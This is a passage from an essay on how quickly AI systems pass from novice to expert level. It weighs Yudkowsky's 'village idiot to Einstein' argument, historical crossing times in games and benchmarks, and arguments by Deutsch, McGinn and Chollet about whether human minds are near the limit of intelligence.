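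The example also assumes that mistakes are final. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *10 year timelines remain unlikely despite deepseek and o3* points out that a person who thinks about a problem for a month will make many mistakes, but these barely affect the result if the person reliably catches them. Suppose both people catch and fix nine out of ten of their mistakes. The weaker person's effective reliability rises to 99%, and they finish about 60% of the time. The stronger person's rises to 99.9%, and they finish 95% of the time. The hundredfold gap shrinks to less than twofold. If only the stronger person checks for mistakes, however, the gap becomes larger than it was originally. Noticing that something has gone wrong may therefore be the most important skill in long projects.

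The same arithmetic applies above the human level. On a 50-step task, a machine with 99.9% reliability per step would look only moderately better than our 99% person, who already finishes about 60% of the time. On a 500-step task, the machine would finish about 61% of the time and the person 0.7%. Testing the machine only on projects that people can already complete would therefore miss most of its advantage.

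### Small defects in one design

None of this shows how hard it is for engineers to get from 90% to 99%. The speed claim rests on the assumption that this step must be easy because nature produces both kinds of people from nearly the same brain. Katja Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, states this argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* and rejects it outright. She argues that the smartest people could be better examples of the same design as everyone else, rather than having a better design.

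Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. You are building your own car, and it's not quite as fast as the slowest one in the yard. Matching the slowest car wouldn't mean you would soon match the fastest. The slowest is a rocket car with a broken fuel tank, which an afternoon of tinkering will fix, but yours isn't a rocket car at all, and turning it into one could take two centuries.

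Her other example is that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's. AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, but this didn't indicate that it would soon pass the level of a living one.

Grace also gives a reason to expect large differences between people, however hard the design is to improve. Every generation adds new harmful mutations to the human genome, and natural selection removes some of the old ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each child gets one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and that each such mutation reduces its carrier's expected number of surviving children by 1%. Selection then removes about 1% of these mutations per generation, so gains and losses balance when the average person carries about 100. By chance, most people would carry between 80 and 120, and those with fewer would tend to think better.

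Geneticists call this accumulated burden mutational load. The average in the example depends only on how often mutations appear and how strongly selection acts on them, not on how hard it would be to invent a better brain. We would see clever and less clever people however hard that was, so we can infer little about the difficulty from seeing them. Grace allows one exception. The spread among people would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation happened to track the difficulty of designing a typical improvement.

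This reply defeats the inference from step 3 to step 4 if mutational load could plausibly explain much of the variation in human intelligence. It doesn't show that AI will cross the human range slowly. The builder in the rocket-car story lacks the good design, but AI developers may or may not be in that position. If they already have a method that keeps working as they add computing power and data, a weak model and a strong one might differ much as two cars in the yard do. Developers could then move from one to the other quickly, but the evidence for that would come from their models, not from human brains.

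### Explanations for a wide range

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and used computer Go to illustrate it. He began to doubt it when he saw Grace's records of other programs, including chess programs that took about fifty years to rise from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. In his essay, he tries to explain how the human range could be so wide when human brains are so similar.

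He starts with mutational load, which he thinks leaves too much out. It explains why people differ, but not why the difference between an average person and Einstein should look large next to that between a mouse and an average person.

So he considers whether people are bad at chess because their brains evolved for something else. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one in the game. The computer is fast, but her calculator does only a couple of operations per second. Human brains may do chess and algebra in a similarly roundabout way, and people may differ greatly in how much of their brain's underlying power they can use for such tasks. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested something similar in 2008. Einstein and the village idiot both learned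 a language without lessons, and both can recognise objects and understand what other people want. They may differ far more in deliberate reasoning.

This explanation predicts a narrow human range for abilities that evolution built directly. Alexander thought driving was a counterexample. Driving relies on seeing objects and coordinating movement, which brains have done for hundreds of millions of years. But in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best, suggesting that the human range was wide even for this ability.

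Perhaps self-driving cars never had a single level of ability. A car may have far better reflexes than any person but be far worse at coping with ice or a deer in the road, so that its average falls somewhere inside the human range. Alexander accepts this but finds it suspicious that the average falls there so often. A commenter replied to a closely related puzzle that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance, which seems right. Nobody organises a match between a person and a computer at adding up spreadsheets, so such lopsided results are never recorded.

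His boldest suggestion is that the ordinary view was correct and humans are vastly more intelligent than other animals. On a made-up scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Harmful mutations could then leave people far below Einstein but still well above any ape. An AI project that took five years to reach 20 and kept the same pace would need another 45 years to reach 200, including more than 37 years between the village idiot and Einstein.

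The biological evidence that the human range is narrow is ambiguous. Alexander uses the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and humans if measured by ratio (5 against 3), but smaller if measured by subtraction (2 against 5). Alexander also compares brain volumes, which ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men and range from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. He calls the spread among the men about equal to the gap between the smallest of them and a chimpanzee. That is a bit generous, since the spread is 450 and the gap at least 550, but the two are closer than Yudkowsky's drawing would suggest. As Alexander says, brain volume is a poor proxy for intelligence.

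If he is right that the human range is wide, AI could still progress quickly. Evolution would have produced an enormous increase in intelligence in a few million years, which is very quick for evolution. That would suggest that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but then easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. Progress could also be slow even if the range is narrow.

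### What survives

Yudkowsky's argument is sound as a claim about design. Human brains are variations on one design, so the gap between the least able person and Einstein is a poor measure of the range of possible minds. Expecting AI to stop at Einstein's level because no person has gone further is the mistake the drawing was meant to expose. But the drawing doesn't establish how far beyond Einstein's level intelligence can go, and an argument about that has to start from something other than human variation.

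As a claim about ability, the third step holds only for some measures. As a claim about speed, the argument depends on how fast machines improve, which it doesn't specify. In the 50-step task, an AI system that starts at 90% reliability per step would reach 99% in 3.3 years if its error rate halved every year, in a little over three months if it halved every month, and in 33 years if it halved every decade.

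A weaker version of the speed claim holds up. If errors halve every year, the system's chance of finishing the project rises from 0.5% to 8% after one year, 28% after two and 53% after three. A manager who cares only about finished projects would have dismissed the system in the first year and be relying on it by the third. When work has many steps, steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden jump in the ability to do the whole task, and this would happen even if the human range were wide.

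In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded on social media that he had underestimated the distance, and he later explained that he meant the time AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. As he described it, the mistake was not about how much room there is above the human range. He also pointed out that this period was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. That is about five years, which is still far longer than the single day in Alexander's version.

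## How long machines took to pass from novice to expert level

Machines have already gone from beginner to expert level at several tasks, so we can check the speed claim against dates. Dates also avoid the problem that Yudkowsky's line has no units. We don't need to know how much better a chess grandmaster is than a beginner, only the years in which programs matched each of them.

AI Impacts published a series of such histories in 2020. Most of them are about games.

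### From beginner to champion

In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1,500 and the highest rating any person had reached at 2,882. The first complete chess program, which ran on an IBM mainframe in 1957, seems to have played at about 800. A program called Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006, so programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the human record. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but a player can win one match against a higher-rated opponent.

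The figure for 1957 comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source. Even if programs had reached 800 only in 1969, they would still have needed 37 years. The ratings show no slowdown near the top of the human range. The best program gained about 43 points a year up to 2006 and about 47 a year from then until 2020.

Crossing times for other board games are similar, but the evidence is weaker. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates more than 30 years, from some point before 1987 until AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017. Her starting point rests on informed guesses, because early Go programs rarely played in tournaments. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives a crossing time of about 38 years, and at least 33. The evidence that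 a 1956 program had reached beginner level includes a rise in IBM's share price after the company showed the program to shareholders. The endpoint is 1994, when the program Chinook took the world title after drawing all six games against the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer.

According to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), programs could probably beat a new player at StarCraft, a video game in which two players build armies and fight in real time, when it came out in 1998. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who had finished around 13th in that year's championship standings. Programs therefore took about 20 years to reach a high professional level, though that does not mean they could beat every player. How AlphaStar compares with people also depends on whether it may give commands faster than a human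 hand can. Fortune's *artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game starcraft 2* (2019) reports that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players a year after that match.

Among the older cases, machines passed from novice to expert level fastest in labelling photographs. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the untrained human level by having five people try the task, and their median error was 19%. The trained level was the 5.1% error of one annotator who had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred pictures. A neural network called AlexNet had an error of 15.3% in 2012, and another network reached 4.5% in 2015, so machines took three years to cross the range. The range was also much narrower than in chess, because the annotator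 had far less training than a grandmaster.

Machines can take years to close even a small gap with experts. Doctors look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the back of the eye. The first programs for this task were just below expert level, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found that programs took about ten more years to reach it.

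### Results since 2024

Codeforces runs live programming contests online and rates competitors on a scale much like Elo's. OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, tested its models on contests held after their training data ended. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, earned a rating of 808 and beat 11% of competitors. Among the models OpenAI had trained to reason at length, the first, o1-preview, reached 1,258, its successor o1 reached 1,673, and an early version of o3 reached 2,724, ahead of 99.8% of competitors. OpenAI published this 1,916-point gain over GPT-4o nine months after GPT-4o's release, whereas chess programs took 49 years to gain about 2,100 points.

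At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, an OpenAI system finished in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Ginsburg's *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that an Nvidia system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 contest, under the same limits on time and submissions as the students, while the best student scored 498.27. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) describes a final in Tokyo where OpenAI's system competed against twelve adult champions and solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the humans solved. A year earlier, OpenAI's models weren't good enough to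 enter the algorithm division.

Progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) took about as long. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but needed two to three days. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold in 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each claimed a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved, according to *AI scores 100% at top maths contest* (AFP in The Straits Times, 2026). An investor announced perfect scores for four more models, but AI agents had graded those answers, while the Olympiad's organisers graded the two Chinese entries, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

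FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is well beyond the level of school contests, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38%. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026), an article on Sina by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

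The newest of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best model available when the test was released in March 2026 scored 0.50%. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its standard harness, the software it uses to connect different companies' models to the games so that it can compare them.

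| Task | Earlier result | Later result | Time between | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956: beginner level | 1994: level with the champion | About 38 years | Beginner, world champion |
| Chess | 1957: about 800 Elo | 2006: 2,902 Elo | 49 years | Beginner 800, best person 2,882 |
| Go | Before 1987: beginner level | 2017: beat the top-ranked player | Over 30 years | Beginner, top-ranked player |
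| StarCraft | 1998: beginner level | 2018: beat a strong professional | About 20 years | New player, high-level professional |
| ImageNet | 2012: 15.3% error | 2015: 4.5% error | 3 years | Untrained people 19%, trained annotator 5.1% |
| Codeforces | May 2024: 11th percentile | February 2025: 99.8th percentile | 9 months | Competitors on the site |
| IOI | 2024: 49th percentile | 2026: above the best contestant | 2 years | Leading school students |
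| IMO | 2024: silver medal | 2026: two claimed perfect scores | 2 years | Leading school students |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025: about 5% | September 2026: 97.6%, corrected set | 14 months | Research mathematicians |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026: 0.50% | September 2026: 62.7% | Under 6 months | People, who can solve every game |

Among the recent cases, only Codeforces covers roughly the range from novice to expert, and even its novices chose to enter programming contests. The Olympiads have no novice level, because the contestants are among the best school students in their countries, and most adults would fall far short of a middling result.

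Tier 4 starts at an even higher level. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Almost anyone else would score zero, so a model at 5% was already ahead of nearly everybody. ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite limitation. People with no special training can solve its games, so a high score shows that a machine is near ordinary human performance, but not how it compares with an expert.

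Machines took half a century to cross the human range in chess and nine months in Codeforces, so no single figure holds for every domain. All of the crossings took much longer than the single day in Alexander's illustration, but several took less than the roughly five years that Yudkowsky now allows.

### Why chess took so long

The time a machine takes to pass from novice to expert level depends on how much improvement the task requires and how fast developers increase the resources they put into their machines. Chess shows this well because there are long records of both ratings and computing power.

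A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies. If each player had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead, a million. Each further move takes ten times as much computation. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) cites a finding that looking one move further ahead adds about 200 rating points. Computers therefore had to improve exponentially for ratings to rise at a steady rate.

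Deep Blue's engineers used the same figure, 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed, when they planned the hardware to beat Kasparov. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes that figure and gives its own estimate of 242 points, based on 31 programs. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the two figures are roughly 60 and 73 points per doubling.

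Suppose that a program has to climb 1,800 points, from a weak 1,000 to a champion's 2,800, and that each doubling of computation adds 60 points:

$$\frac{1800}{60} = 30 \text{ doublings}$$

Thirty doublings multiply the computation by about a billion. At one doubling every two years, going from novice to expert level would take 60 years, or about 49 if the gain were 73 points per doubling. The computation that chess programs used grew only slightly slower than one doubling every two years. It grew by 38% a year on average, which doubles it every two years and two months.

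Modern AI developers increase their inputs much faster. Researchers combine these inputs into a measure called effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result from a third of the computation, effective compute triples with no new hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. They call this estimate conservative, but warn that the errors in the three factors compound and that the true figure could be much larger or smaller.

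If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the same 30 doublings take about nine years. They would take 51 years with better chips alone, and 14 with better chips and algorithms together. Increased spending accounts for the rest of the reduction, but spending that grows by a factor of 2.5 a year rises nearly 4,000-fold over nine years. A laboratory that starts with $1 million can afford that increase. One that already spends $10 billion would have to reach about $38 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year. Effective compute may therefore grow quickly for some years and then slow down, and for that reason alone machines would take longer to go from novice to expert at a skill they start to learn late.

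### Where the chess example breaks down

The value of a doubling isn't constant, even in chess. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* found that halving the thinking time of Stockfish, a leading chess program, lowered its rating by only 14 points, far fewer than the 70 usually quoted. Doublings are worth more to a weak program than to a very strong one, so a single figure for the whole climb is a rough average.

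Researchers also disagree about how much of the progress came from computation. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess performance. But computers and algorithms improved over the same decades, so a statistical fit to computing power can attribute gains from better algorithms to hardware. Thompson and colleagues also mention a study which found that a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer.

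*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* separates the gains from hardware and algorithms by running old and new versions of Stockfish against each other. The 2013 version needed 32 times as much computation to match the 2021 version, while an affordable processor had become only eight times as fast. The author attributes 50–70% of the gain to algorithms. Multiplying 32 by 8 gives a 256-fold rise in effective compute over eight years, or one doubling a year. That is twice the pace in the example, but far short of tenfold.

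Even tenfold growth in computation a year can't account for the rise in Codeforces ratings. At 200 points per tenfold increase, nine months would add about 150 points, but OpenAI's models gained 1,916. OpenAI attributes the rise to reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which models practise on problems whose answers can be checked. Such training was new for language models that reason at length, so developers could probably increase it much faster than total computation. GPT-4o had also been trained on a great deal of code, and the later training may have taught its successors to use knowledge that it had but couldn't apply. Models can therefore pass from novice to expert quickly because developers found a new method, and annual growth in computing power doesn't predict when that will happen.

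Some of the gain came from letting the model work longer on each problem. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming, which raised its rating to 1,807. Without more training, discarding every program that failed the sample tests raised the rating to 2,092, and a fuller system for choosing among many attempts raised it to 2,214.

A rating can also make steady progress look slow. As *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains, Elo is the logarithm of another measure, Bradley-Terry strength. If two players have strengths γ₁ and γ₂ and there are no draws, the first wins a share of games equal to

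$$\frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_1 + \gamma_2}$$

A player with three times an opponent's strength wins 75% of the games. On the Elo scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength. Deep Blue's engineers expected ten times the speed to add 200 points, which would roughly triple a program's strength. A program that keeps gaining a fixed number of Elo points therefore keeps multiplying its strength, but it overtakes the world champion in the same year on either scale.

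### Flaws in the evidence

The FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable, because many of the original problems contained mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so even a perfect mathematician might have lost marks on up to 38% of the original set. But these mistakes can't explain the climb in scores. Even if all 19 flawed problems had been impossible to get right, the best score in July 2025 would have been under 10% on the other 31.

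Another worry is that developers train their models on the test problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI was using before the correction, along with their solutions. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. Cheating would produce the opposite result, though the groups are too small for the gap to mean much. Leaked answers are even less likely to explain a later score of 97.6%, because a model that knew only the shared problems would have failed most of the others.

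Contests have an advantage here because the organisers write new problems every year, but the results depend heavily on the rules. The OpenAI system that came in the 49th percentile at the 2024 informatics Olympiad scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem allowed to students. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, enough for gold. Codeforces ratings also vary with the type of contest. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1,834 in one of the easier divisions and 1,433 in a harder one, where problems require more original observations.

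Developers tested poker programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, so *AI Performance on Human Tasks* could not date when programs reached beginner level. It counts 18 years from better-than-average play in 1997 to an "unbeatable" program in 2015. But a program from 2007 had already beaten a group of professionals, and using that as the end point would shorten the span to about ten years.

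Benchmark designers and the organisers of matches between people and machines choose tests that machines have a chance of passing soon. This selection is probably the most serious problem, because the famous cases will include too many in which machines went quickly from novice to expert. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) make a related complaint in *FrontierMath Erdős*, that companies announce when AI has solved an open problem in mathematics but don't publish the failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much help people gave.

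To remedy this, they fixed a list of 68 unsolved problems in advance and gave every model the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, scored 3%, and the other four models scored zero. Scores on Tier 4 also began low, at about 5%, so a low first score doesn't indicate how long models will take to reach a high one.

In some skills, machines have not passed quickly from novice to expert. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an older survey, rated machines below people at handling physical objects, except in specific tasks. Programming and mathematics suit machines unusually well, because a computer can check many of the answers and a model can practise on huge numbers of problems without anyone watching. A robot learning to fold laundry practises more slowly, because it has to wait for the cloth to fall and may need someone to pick it up before the next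 attempt.

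## Whether human minds are already close to the best possible

Chess programs passed the highest human rating in 2006 and kept improving at about the same pace, so people were far from the limit in chess. But chess may be unusual, and several writers have argued that human minds are already close to the limit in things that matter more. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can already understand anything that any mind could understand. Chollet holds that learning efficiency has a maximum. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that in many real tasks, people with good tools already do about as well as anyone could. Each of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

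### Deutsch's universal explainers

A computer is universal if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In this sense, a cheap phone can do everything a supercomputer can. Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that thinking is a form of computation and that the brain is a universal computer. He concludes that human brains can think anything a machine can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which he says technology can equalise.

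In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch argued that if another kind of mind had a special organ for mathematical insight that humans lack, we could add an artificial one. Any such organ would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, he said, so a device that computed the same signals could do its job.

Apart from hardware limits, a mind might also lack the right concepts. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if Rees means we lack speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper always have. If Rees means a limit that no tool could overcome, Deutsch says he is claiming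 that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", able to explain anything that has an explanation. On this view, a superintelligent machine might think faster than we do, but we could reach any thought it had.

The hardware argument gives less support than it seems to for the claim that human minds are close to the best possible. Deutsch told Patel he would guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If so, apes and people have much the same hardware, and the enormous difference in what they understand comes from software. There could then be a program as far above ours as ours is above the ape's. Deutsch can rule that out only if human software is already universal, which he offers as a conjecture. In the book, he allows that there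 could be several levels of universality and only "tentatively" assumes that people reached them in a single jump.

Patel asked Deutsch about the "village idiot" in Yudkowsky's drawing. More than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of an adult literacy survey, which means they can't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that a group that large can't have defective hardware, so they must differ in knowledge and in what they want. He compared them with a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel then brought up identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents may be responding to some unnoticed trait that the twins share.

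That answer is weak because it relies on a trait that nobody has found. But he doesn't need it, because people could be born with different speed and memory and still be able to understand the same things eventually.

### What a person could compute in a lifetime

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that Deutsch confuses universality in theory with performance in practice, since all universal computers can run the same programs but are not equally capable. A person with enough paper can eventually carry out any program by hand, but this can take a very long time. At one step per second and without sleep, they would need almost 32 years to do what a processor running a billion steps per second does in one second.

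A language model would take the person far longer. If a model has 100 billion adjustable numbers and uses each for one multiplication and one addition to produce each fragment of a word, the person would need more than 6,300 years per fragment.

Deutsch accepts that time matters, and told Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he argues that we don't have to work by hand. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He therefore calls it a fallacy to worry that machines are uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware.

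He is right about calculation, since anyone with a laptop can now do sums that would once have taken a lifetime. Understanding is harder to delegate to a machine. One commenter on the forum post points out that people can build a simulation, and even prove that it works, without understanding what happens in it. In kindergarten, the commenter could have learned to manipulate the symbols of formal logic, but would have had no idea why anyone would do so. The commenter agrees that people could come to understand anything if engineers slowly merged better hardware into their brains.

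The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister give a reason to doubt that external tools are enough. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion. One of their examples is a fast typist, who manages 120 words a minute at about five letters a word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit:

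$$\frac{120 \times 5}{60} \times 1 \text{ bit} = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

They find similar rates in other activities and conclude that the bottleneck is in the brain rather than the fingers. They therefore expect a person with a brain implant to exchange information with a computer at about 10 bits per second too, no faster than by telephone.

The estimate measures how much a person does, not how well they choose what to do. Picking one of two research projects takes a single bit, and a good pick can be worth more than a year of typing. But if Zheng and Meister are right, people would have to change the brain itself to match a machine's speed, because connecting it to a faster computer wouldn't be enough.

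Deutsch could accept that, because he expects technology to augment brains. His claim is then about what people could become, and it allows for minds much more capable than people's are now. Whether people could catch up with a faster machine would depend on how long the changes took, which universality does not determine.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks some explanations will always be beyond us. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. A rat's mind is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, a monkey's mind is closed to things that humans can grasp, and McGinn sees no reason why human minds should be an exception.

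McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We know about our own consciousness through introspection and about neurons through the senses, but we never observe neurons through introspection or consciousness through the senses. He concludes that neither source can give us the concept that would link the two.

Physicists have concepts of things nobody can perceive or introspect, such as the curvature of spacetime. McGinn replies that we form such concepts by extending what we perceive, so theories about the brain will only lead to more physical concepts. It isn't clear why that must be so, and physicists have used mathematics to develop concepts far removed from anything they can picture.

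Deutsch told Patel that to call something impossible, you need to explain why. McGinn offers an explanation, so Deutsch would have to show what is wrong with it. Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural doesn't do that, because McGinn thinks that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation and that a different sort of mind might find it easy to understand.

Nobody can settle this question by looking for a thought that people can't have, because we couldn't recognise one if we found it. Even if McGinn is right that there are such thoughts, AI wouldn't necessarily do any better, since a machine that learned its concepts from human writing might have the same limits.

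### Chollet's ball

Chollet argues that there is a limit to how efficiently a mind can learn. In a post quoted in Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound and says people are wrong to picture it as an unbounded quantity like height. The ratio is the one in his 2019 definition, the skill a system gains from a given amount of experience. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, since once the ball is nearly round, any further improvement is marginal. Towell reports that Chollet thinks people are already close to the bound, but Chollet doesn't say how close they are in the quoted passage.

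A guessing game shows what such a bound looks like. One player picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and the other has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Asking about one number at a time takes about 500 questions on average, while halving the possibilities each time takes at most 10, because ten halvings can separate 1,024 numbers. No intelligence can reliably do better. A person who takes 12 questions is therefore already close to the best possible, and a superintelligence would need only two fewer.

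We can calculate the best score in this game only because we know the possible answers and that all of them are equally likely. Suppose the first player picks 7 half the time. The best opening question is now "Is it 7?", and the average drops to about six:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 11 = 6$$

A player who keeps halving still needs about ten, and is no longer near the optimum. So we can't say how close a learner is to perfect without knowing which problems it will face and how often. Scientists have no list of the possible laws of nature with their probabilities. AIXI is a formal optimum, but only for one way of assigning those probabilities. Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score.

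Towell supports this point with the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. He thinks people are nearly optimal only for the kind of problem their ancestors faced, such as keeping track of about seven companions or planning about seven steps with a tool. He gives no evidence for the figure of seven, but he is right that a mind can be nearly optimal for the problems evolution tested it on without being so for others.

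Hector Zenil, one of the researchers behind the SuperARC test, offers another standard in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). He defines superintelligence as flawless performance at finding patterns and predicting whatever can be predicted. In principle, we could measure how far people fall short of a perfect score. But SuperARC's main test uses short strings of zeros and ones, and how close someone comes to perfection on those may have little to do with how close they come in biology.

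We can measure how people compare with current machines. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or fragments of words) by adulthood, while the leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much. The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches, as well as whatever evolution built into the brain. Even taken at face value, it shows that machines are inefficient, which doesn't mean that people are near the limit.

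### What speed and memory would add

Suppose Chollet is right, and that people already get 80% of the skill that an ideal learner could get from the same experience. More efficient learning could then raise our skill by at most a quarter. But skill also depends on the amount of experience, which his argument doesn't limit. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person but ran 1,000 times faster would get through a 40-year career in about 15 days. A thousand such machines that pooled what they learned could accumulate 40,000 years of experience in the same time.

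This works only where a machine can get experience as fast as it can use it, as in mathematics and programming. A machine studying how trees grow has to wait for them to grow. The thousand machines would also need to work on different things, or they would mostly learn the same lessons.

Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) makes a similar reply to an earlier essay by Chollet. That essay, quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, argued that human intelligence is mostly in our civilisation and its tools rather than in our brains, and that the environment is the bottleneck. Windows on Theory answers that ordinary people have made a lot of progress in 200,000 years. If we could simulate a larger population of average people at a faster speed, they would make discoveries sooner without any of them being cleverer than we are.

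According to Towell, Chollet answers that people can get most of the machine's advantages in speed and memory from external tools. Towell thinks this fails for working memory, the handful of items a person can keep in mind at once. You can write 500 variables in a notebook but still think about only around seven of them together.

Some patterns don't show up in small groups of variables. For example, a lamp with three switches might light whenever an odd number of them are on. If you know the positions of only two switches, you can't tell whether the lamp is lit, but if you know all three, you can. With 500 variables there are about 1.5 quadrillion groups of seven. A person who checked one group per second would need about 47 million years, and might still miss a pattern that involved eight variables.

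Towell underestimates how useful a notebook is, though. Someone who knows the rule for the lamp can handle 500 switches by counting them one at a time. Working memory mainly limits which rules people can discover unaided, and people can write programs to search for the others.

Towell's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how its many parts affect one another, and biologists had worked on the problem for decades with supercomputers. Towell sees the program's success as proof that machines can reason in ways that people can't. But people built AlphaFold, so Chollet could count it as one more external tool. People now have the shapes but can't follow how the program found them. That is enough for a chemist who can check a prediction in the laboratory, but much less satisfactory for someone deciding whether to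 trust a plan that no one can check.

### Human limits in real tasks

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people owe their power more to technology than to biology, so the limits of an unaided brain are a poor guide to what people can achieve. They think there are relatively few real-world tasks where human limitations would let AI far outperform people, as it does in chess. They don't expect it to do so at predicting political events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In forecasting, they expect AI to do no meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of people with simple automated tools.

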